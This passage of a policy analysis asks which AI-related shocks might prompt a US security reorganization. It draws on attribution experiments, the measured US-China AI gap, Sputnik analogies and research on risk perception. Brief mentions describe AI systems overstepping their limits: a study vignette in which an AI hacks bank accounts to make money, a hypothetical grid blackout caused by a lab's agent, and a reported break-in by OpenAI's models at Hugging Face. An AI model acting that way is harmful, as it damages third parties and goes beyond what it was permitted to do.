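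Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation against states and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. But respondents judged domestic and international attacks in broadly similar ways, which counts against the view that the enemy has to be foreign.

A state can also weaken the reaction to an attack by having others carry it out. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, about an attack that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians in Somalia. When Iran's army carried it out, 27% of the cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. The share fell to 7% when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians,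 but a drop of this size suggests that knowing who is behind an attack does not determine whom people want to punish. Denying involvement may have a similar effect. *Denying the obvious*, a study of actions that are secret in name only, found that a state's denials reduced support for escalation.

Researchers disagree more about how much the amount of harm matters. Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed simulated news reports to 2,028 people in three countries. They found that only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support, mainly by making people angry. But Inkstick's *Ladder theory part II* reports that people in Leal and Musgrave's experiment thought billions of dollars in damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. More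 than 57% of the 2,500 people in a poll described in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* preferred a non-offensive response to SolarWinds, a spying operation that killed nobody.

The experiment most relevant to reorganizations measured support for new security policies. Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The reports increased support for stringent cybersecurity rules because they made people feel more threatened. People who saw deadly attacks tended to favor requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw nonlethal attacks tended to favor more oversight. The experiment did not compare culprits, so it cannot show whether naming an enemy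 would have increased support further.

Studies that add AI are only beginning to appear. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. When they rated how far each had caused the losses, the AI averaged 80 and the user 42. They also gave the AI much higher ratings for blame. The public might therefore accept AI's role in an event quickly, even when a person set the system going. But the finding may not apply to an attack by a hostile government, because the user in the story had an innocent goal. No published experiment seems to compare responses to the same state attack with and without AI, which would help most here.

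### One blackout, four culprits

Suppose that in January an intruder shuts down the power grid in several Midwestern states for three days, and 60 people die of cold. The damage is the same in each version below. The last column is a judgment based on the cases and experiments above.

| Culprit | Is AI's role provable? | Who acted? | Was a state responsible? | Who would probably gain power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
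| A foreign state using AI | Yes, if a company hosted the model | A known hacking group | Yes, but official blame takes weeks or months | Military and intelligence agencies |
| Criminals using a Chinese open-weight model | Perhaps only after police seize their computers | A gang | No, though many people suspect China | Law enforcement and officials who control technology imports |
| An American laboratory's own agent | Yes, if the company cooperates | No hostile group | No | Civilian regulators, perhaps a new safety body |
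| Nobody who can be named | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Grid and emergency agencies |

An AI attack by a foreign state is the clearest path to a security reorganization. It would combine deaths with a hostile government to blame, and many Americans already expect such an attack. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans thought it very likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years. The public would probably direct most of its anger at the foreign state rather than at AI. If that state worked through a criminal gang and denied involvement, the reaction could be much weaker, as it was among the West Point cadets.

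In the criminal version, a gang could download the Chinese model without anyone in China knowing, so the model's origin would not show who ordered the attack. Many Americans might not care about the distinction because they give rivals little benefit of the doubt, and politicians who already wanted to ban Chinese models would have an example to cite. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, suggests that the official response would be more limited. The FBI named the DarkSide gang in May 2021, three days after the company discovered the attack. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility because the criminals were in Russia. By the end of the month, the Transportation Security Administration had ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, which required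 no reorganization.

If an American laboratory caused an accident, there would be no foreign adversary to blame, but people would still want someone held responsible. After the AI break-ins of 2026, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 8% chose the government. About two-thirds wanted companies to be legally liable, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing.

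Anger at a company can change institutions quickly. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded on 20 April 2010, and 29 days later the Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the agency that regulated offshore drilling. This was faster than the creation of ARPA after Sputnik and, as with ARPA, one cabinet secretary could order it alone. But the break-up was a reform of industrial regulation, and a blackout caused by a laboratory's AI agent could well lead to the same kind of reform. That would count as a security reorganization only if it gave a new or existing body security powers, such as authority over how laboratories guard their most capable models.

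When nobody can identify who caused an event, the main risk is delay. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and people immediately suspected a cyberattack. Seven weeks later, Spain's government published its findings, which blamed failures to control voltage. An American inquiry into an unexplained blackout could easily take as long, and utilities, software suppliers and AI companies would all have reasons to dispute its conclusions.

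Yet the anthrax letters of 2001 show that an unsolved attack can still change government. They killed five people, and many Americans suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. In June 2002 a new law on bioterrorism created a senior post for public health emergencies in the health department. The FBI did not announce until 2008 that it believed the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The change did not depend on proving who sent the letters, because they came weeks after 11 September, when Americans already had an enemy in mind.

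### Necessary, sufficient or an accelerant

A reorganization does not require attribution to a foreign adversary. Hurricane Katrina led to one without any human enemy, and Congress passed the anthrax law six years before the FBI named anyone. The largest reorganizations, such as those of 1947 and 2002, did involve a foreign adversary, so one may be necessary for changes on that scale, but there are too few cases to be sure.

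Attribution to a foreign adversary is not sufficient either. After the Sony attack, President Barack Obama set up a small centre to combine intelligence on cyber threats, with a planned staff of about 50 and no authority to collect intelligence itself. After SolarWinds, Biden ordered tighter rules for federal software and created a review board that could not compel anyone to testify. Congress did establish a National Cyber Director in the White House that winter, but both houses had already passed the bill when FireEye exposed the operation.

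A foreign adversary is better described as an accelerant, although the evidence that it speeds up reorganization is surprisingly weak. The law passed after Hurricane Katrina, which involved no adversary, took about 13 months. The Homeland Security Act took slightly longer after 11 September, but it was a far bigger undertaking. An adversary has a clearer effect on who receives the new powers, since it favours the military and intelligence agencies over civilian regulators. Formal attribution can also delay reorganization if Congress waits for it. A suspect whom most people find plausible in the first week may do more to prompt a reorganization than one whom the government proves guilty four months later.

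## A measurable gap and a demonstrated Chinese lead

A rival can alarm a country without attacking it if people can see that the rival is ahead. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, people could confirm its lead without relying on officials. Amateur radio operators picked up the satellite's signal on shortwave sets, and people went outside at dusk to watch part of its rocket cross the sky.

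In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The public could not see the missiles, but anyone could compare that figure with the American total. Officials can use a number like that as a target and tell when they have reached it. The opposition can use it as a simple accusation, as John F. Kennedy did with the "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. People who disagreed about why the country had fallen behind could still agree on the figure. A general worry that the Soviets were good at science would have been much harder to turn into a budget or a law.

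The gap was also false. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. Belief in the gap still had effects. In August 1958, when many members of Congress thought the Soviets were pulling ahead, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense more authority over the armed services, though Eisenhower also had older reasons for wanting this. Kennedy's administration kept expanding the American missile force after learning that the gap was false.

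Karl Mueller similarly argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe a rival's AI can do. If they fear that it will soon make a disarming first strike possible, they may attack first, even if such a strike is unrealistic.

### How to measure an AI gap

Satellites cannot photograph an AI model's capabilities as they can a launcher, so researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and combine the scores. The research group Epoch AI puts models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored about 145. The best American model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 154, nine points higher. An earlier Google model had reached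 145 at the end of March, which put DeepSeek-V3.2 eight months behind.

A lead that stays at six months can still grow in ability if the best models start improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would equal nearly seven months. But Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points and only four months. One explanation is that the best models were improving faster than the old trend, so each month represented more points.

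The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from exam design, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

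CAISI (2026) reports the results on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was similar in ability to GPT-5, an American model, and concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

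Estimates of the gap in computing power vary widely, even though computing power comes in chips and so looks easier to count. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has estimated that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese executives described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than their own, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. These figures measure somewhat different things, but their spread suggests that chips are harder to count than missiles turned out to be.

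A country can also lead in AI use without having the best model. Many Chinese models are open-weight and cheap to run. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less than frontier models (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Williams warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

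### The gap in late 2026

At an event on 5 October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so" and credited it largely to chips. Ylli Bajraktari, who used to lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, agreed that the United States was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck" (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

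Most measurements fall within a few months of Sullivan's figure. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). In September a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). But the newest estimate, reported on 27 November, is that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) among the pressures on Chinese companies (Ahmed, *Beijing's AI ambitions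 are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But a few percentage points can separate a model that usually finishes a hard task from one that usually fails. China is not ahead overall on any of these measurements.

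### Four ways to demonstrate a lead

A demonstrated lead is a public achievement by a Chinese AI system that outsiders can check and that no American system matches at the time. It could take at least four forms, which differ in how easily the public would understand them, how easily American officials could deny them, and what they would mean for military power.

**First place on public benchmarks.** China has already come close. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a public test of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) ran the next day. Other rankings were less dramatic. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of the blogger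 scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A week after the launch, British and American government testers published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A first-place ranking is easy to publicize, but officials can respond by citing a different test, and skill at building websites has little military relevance.

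**A cyber or military feat.** A successful cyber operation would mean more to the Pentagon, but such operations are usually secret and Beijing routinely denies hacking, so it would count as a demonstration only if China claimed it. An open military exercise, such as one with a large swarm of autonomous drones, would be easier to show off. Sceptics could call it staged, and they might be right, but a staged display can still cause alarm. At a Soviet air show in 1955, the same few bombers reportedly flew past more than once, and American observers counted a much larger fleet. This contributed to a "bomber gap" scare, which came before the one over missiles.

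China could demonstrate a lead with a scientific result that no American system can match. A mathematical proof that a computer can check would be very hard to deny, but it would be difficult to show that American systems could not have found it. Once a solution is public, nobody can run a fair test, and an American company might say that an unreleased model had already solved the problem. Most such results would also mean little to the public or the military. An exception would be a practical method for breaking encryption that American forces rely on, which might be the closest AI equivalent of Sputnik because it too would be a peaceful achievement with clear military uses.

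**A Chinese system that plainly automates AI research.** Such a system would design and run the experiments that produce its own successors, with little human help. This event could matter most, because a lead might then grow by itself instead of shrinking as others copied it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, on how even a small initial lead could become decisive. But outsiders would see only the results, perhaps a small company releasing much better models every few weeks, and could attribute them to smuggled chips or copying. Specialists and intelligence officers would probably be the first to be alarmed.

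The table summarizes these judgments.

| Demonstration | Would the public understand it? | Could American officials deny it? | Military meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place on public benchmarks | Yes, as a headline | Easily, by citing other tests | Slight |
| Cyber or military feat | Yes, if people see the effects | Partly, by questioning who did it or whether it was staged | Direct |
| Unmatched scientific result | Only with experts' help | Hardly, if anyone can check it | Slight, unless it exposes a code or implies a weapon |
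| Automated AI research | Probably not | Easily, until its products appear | Potentially the greatest |

### Why a lead might not register

Even a real Chinese lead might not convince Americans that they had fallen behind, partly because benchmarks are open to dispute. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, rather than eight months old as CAISI estimated. The models looked nearly equal on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on a private test that required rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, but a Chinese critic could still object that CAISI is part of the US government.

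Distillation makes it unclear whose achievement a model is. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to train their models on exchanges with its model Claude, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Moonshot denied using American models, CNN reported in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker in cyber than in other areas. American models refuse many requests to write attack code, so there may have been few such answers to copy. This explanation can reassure Americans only while China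 is level or behind, because distillation would not easily explain a Chinese model that did something no American model could. Stolen weights would also make it unclear who had built a model.

The public also cannot see the strongest models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to shut off access for everyone. If American companies withhold their best models, a Chinese model could top every public ranking even though a better American one existed. Officials might then, like Eisenhower, have evidence that the gap was false but reasons not to publish it.

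Leads in AI are short, too. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Congress took much longer than that to create NASA. But a shock can outlast the lead that caused it. The first American satellite reached orbit on 31 January 1958, a week before the Pentagon set up ARPA and six months before the Space Act. By then the Soviets had launched a second, much heavier satellite, and an American rocket had exploded on live television, so the country still felt behind.

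The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power through decades of adoption across a whole economy, so the country that spreads them most widely gains more than the one that invents them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook its rivals partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, made a similar point about the armed forces in an interview with Pruet and colleagues, saying that new technology is no use to a military that cannot absorb it.

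By this standard China could pull ahead without any demonstration. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes China's approach as open development and rapid deployment, while the leading American laboratories concentrate on expensive frontier models. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government services. It is less clear how well this works, and Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. Either way, adoption happens gradually and gets little news coverage.

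Ding's argument is about how much a lead actually matters, but a reorganization depends on what officials and voters believe. They could react strongly to a Chinese breakthrough that hardly affected the balance of power. This would do harm later if they built institutions to win a race in invention and neglected the slower work of adoption.

### Would a small loss be enough?

American officials have told the public that the country is in an AI race it must win. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). By that month the main disagreement in AI security was about how quickly China was catching up, not whether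 it was, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After so much talk of a race, slipping from slightly ahead to slightly behind would matter more politically than the size of the change suggests, because everyone can understand what losing the lead means.

The response to Kimi K3 partly supports this. The model only came close to the American frontier, yet within eight days the White House had accused its maker of breaking export rules, and President Trump was under pressure to respond, as CNA reported in *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). But an accusation and a test report do not reach even the lowest step on the scale of official reactions. People also used the news to support what they already wanted. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Trump adviser David Sacks warned against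 regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned how much American companies were spending. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had reached the agenda, but the proposals attached to it did not include a new security body.

A small loss may therefore be enough to start a scramble, but a reorganization would also need a plan. The loss may not come soon. At the Beijing conference in January, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might even be widening. Both spoke before Kimi K3 and Zhipu's own successes that summer, so they might be more optimistic now.

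### Too many Sputnik moments

Americans have declared many Sputnik moments. President Obama used the phrase in 2011 to argue for spending on research and clean energy. In 2021 General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called a Chinese test of a hypersonic weapon "very close" to one. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek's sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks that month, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). On 2 July 2026, two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) described a Chinese-trained AI model as today's equivalent of the satellite. By the end of the month, the title of another commentary had called Kimi K3 a "sputnik moment for 'open' AI".

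None of these events produced anything like NASA. The closest parallel to Sputnik may be China's response to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, and two months later Beijing published a national plan for AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment, although officials must have been working on the plan well before the match.

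Repetition has probably weakened the phrase, which now often means only that a Chinese company has released an impressive product. Gul points out that China has dozens of capable laboratories, so there will be many more such releases. Each one that passes without lasting consequences gives officials another reason to wait for the next ranking. But the comparison also reminds people that governments once responded to a rival's success by creating new institutions, and that reminder could help advocates who have a plan. No one seems to have tested experimentally which effect is stronger.

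Overuse of the word "Sputnik" should matter most for events that are alarming only once an expert explains them, such as another Chinese model reaching the top of a leaderboard. If China broke an American military code and proved it in public, people would understand what had happened without the comparison.

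## Dread, vividness and public fear

Public fear, the last of the five features, often has little to do with how many people a danger kills. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new each was and whether people could control it. The answers tended to cluster, and in *Perception of risk* (1987) Slovic described two main dimensions behind them.

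Dread is the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is the degree to which a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to regulate it strictly, while unfamiliarity made less difference. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did.

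Slovic also argued that an accident matters for what it seems to signal about the future. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, gives the example of a train wreck, which can kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends because everyone understands trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that the operators do not understand the technology and that worse will follow.

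Their list of events with a strong signal includes an official who resigns from a company "in conscience". They expected people to conclude that managers were hiding the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic closely fits this description, which may help explain the attention it drew. But earlier resignations from AI companies also fit it and drew less attention.

### How a society amplifies a risk

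Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why small accidents sometimes have enormous consequences. In their account, news of a danger passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each drop some parts of the message and strengthen others. Alarm grows with the volume of information, disputes among experts, dramatic reporting, and words or images that people already associate with disaster. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and these responses have further effects.

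In the 1980s, for example, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Society can also play down a danger, as it does with radon gas in homes, a well-documented hazard that attracts little public interest.

The same thing happens with news about AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, declared in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

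The theory explains reactions afterwards better than it predicts them, since it allows for public concern to be either amplified or dampened. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it a fledgling framework.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on the outcome and largely ignore its odds. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the possible loss was $20 in cash, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, so they plainly understood the odds when only money was at stake.

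If voters treat a remote catastrophe in this way, one frightening incident can create demand for new laws even if experts still consider the catastrophe very unlikely. Sunstein also expected the opposite error, where people may treat a real risk as zero when nothing brings it to mind.

### Vividness and dread

Vividness, or how easily people can picture and remember an event, is separate from dread. A video of a humanoid robot falling over is vivid, but few people dread it. Many people dread losing control of a powerful AI system but have trouble picturing it.

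Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, offer some evidence on whether dread or vividness matters more. They collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, and compared them with existing ratings of the words themselves. Perceived risk had an average correlation of 0.40 with a word's emotional qualities, such as how much fear it arouses, and 0.25 with how concrete the word is and how easily people can picture it. Because these are ratings of words, not of events in the news, they only suggest that emotion matters more than vividness.

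### Three Mile Island and COVID-19

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by mechanical faults and operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released negligible radioactivity and caused no immediate deaths. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 140,000 left.

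Nobody can see radiation, so people had to rely on official statements, which conflicted. News reports said that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the top off the reactor, although engineers soon concluded that it could not. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident and gave people images of a danger they could not see. One of its characters warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

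President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by Dartmouth president John Kemeny, that reported seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It put more blame on the people who ran and regulated nuclear plants than on the equipment. It recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then less than five years old, with an agency under a single head. Carter kept the regulator but gave its chairman more power, and he put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of planning for emergencies outside the plants. The regulator tightened its rules on operator training and control-room design, and the industry set up its own inspection body.

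On the scale of official reactions, the change in emergency planning was a transfer of powers, while the rest was reform within a civilian regulator. Intense public fear produced quick changes, but the more radical proposal still failed. Some of the response may have added to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues note that plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are among the riskiest stages of operation.

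COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. Most have made only limited progress on stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new viruses and improving the air in public buildings. In December 2022 the US Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness by statute, but by mid-2025 it had almost no staff.

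Several differences could explain the contrast. After Three Mile Island, it seemed that reform might still prevent a disaster. COVID-19 was already a disaster, and responding to it took up most of the available money and attention. The remedies after Three Mile Island also fell on one industry and its regulator, while preparing for a pandemic involves hospitals, schools, employers and every level of government. Americans also soon disagreed about how serious the virus was. In a July 2020 Pew survey, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans called it a major threat to public health. Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most, but they do show that the amount of harm doesn't reliably predict the amount of reform.

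### How people rate AI

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) sorted people into four groups by how much dread and unfamiliarity they felt about digital hazards. All four groups rated AI as the least familiar and most uncertain hazard. The study compared AI only with other digital hazards, so it does not show how AI ranks against nuclear power or disease.

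Newer studies also cast some doubt on Slovic's two dimensions. Hussain and colleagues found a strong first dimension that resembled dread, but their second only partly matched unfamiliarity. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study of American views of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, found that ratings of dread, deadliness and catastrophe reliably went together. For two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. This could matter for AI, because an incident might convince people that nobody controls the technology without making it seem catastrophic.

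Nuclear power is also an imperfect comparison because hardly anyone operates a reactor, while many people use AI at work or at home. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people's overall judgments of AI depend more on how useful they think it is than on their fears of harm. A frightening event might therefore have to outweigh people's good experiences with AI.

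Experiments on how people react to AI accidents are scarce, and the best ones concern cars. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu ran five experiments in which 1,267 people read about crashes with either a human or a computer driving. People judged the crashes with self-driving cars more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed, and even when the self-driving car had not caused the crash. The researchers attributed the difference to people's existing negative feelings about the technology. A blackout might also seem worse if people learned that AI was involved, although nobody appears to have tested this.

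Other experiments vary how AI in general is portrayed. Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people more to begin with (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

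A longer argument may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI threatens humanity. The median estimate of the risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject tended to change their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. An audience whose median estimate starts at 50% is also very different from the general public.

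### What Americans feared in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on a June survey that asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. In that survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

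Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reasonably concludes from this that most Americans believe such a risk exists. But the question asks about what AI "could potentially" do, not how likely it is, so a person who puts the odds at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned.

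Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited people, and negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In October, for example, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17% called it "extremely bad" while 2% called it "extremely good".

The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have had little effect on at least one measure of public concern about AI. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Coxon's warning had reached an enormous audience, the figure was 53%. The question may have missed any rise in fear of a catastrophe, since someone can fear one and still expect little harm in daily life.

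People also have different fears about AI, and these concern different parts of government. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, which is mainly a matter for economic policy. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Dealing with misuse is familiar work for police and intelligence agencies, but fear of autonomous systems could build support for a new technical body.

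People can also worry about AI without making it a political priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Neither result shows that voters care more about AI than about prices or health care, or that they would change their vote over it.

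Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem is a better test because it is open-ended. In 2025, about 1% of Americans or fewer named AI or other advancing technology. That share could rise suddenly. Hardly anyone named terrorism in the summer of 2001, but 46% did that October. An AI event would have to turn what is now a mild worry for most people into their main concern.

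### How fear divides by party

Public fear is more useful to someone trying to pass a law when both parties share it than when it is concentrated in one. Concern about AI has shifted between the parties within a few years. In 2021, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* associated conservative views with greater dislike of AI that makes important decisions, and suggested that dread might widen the political difference. By November 2025, the parties were about equally worried. Pew Research Center (2025) found that since 2023 concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen from 46% to 51% among Democrats. In the June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

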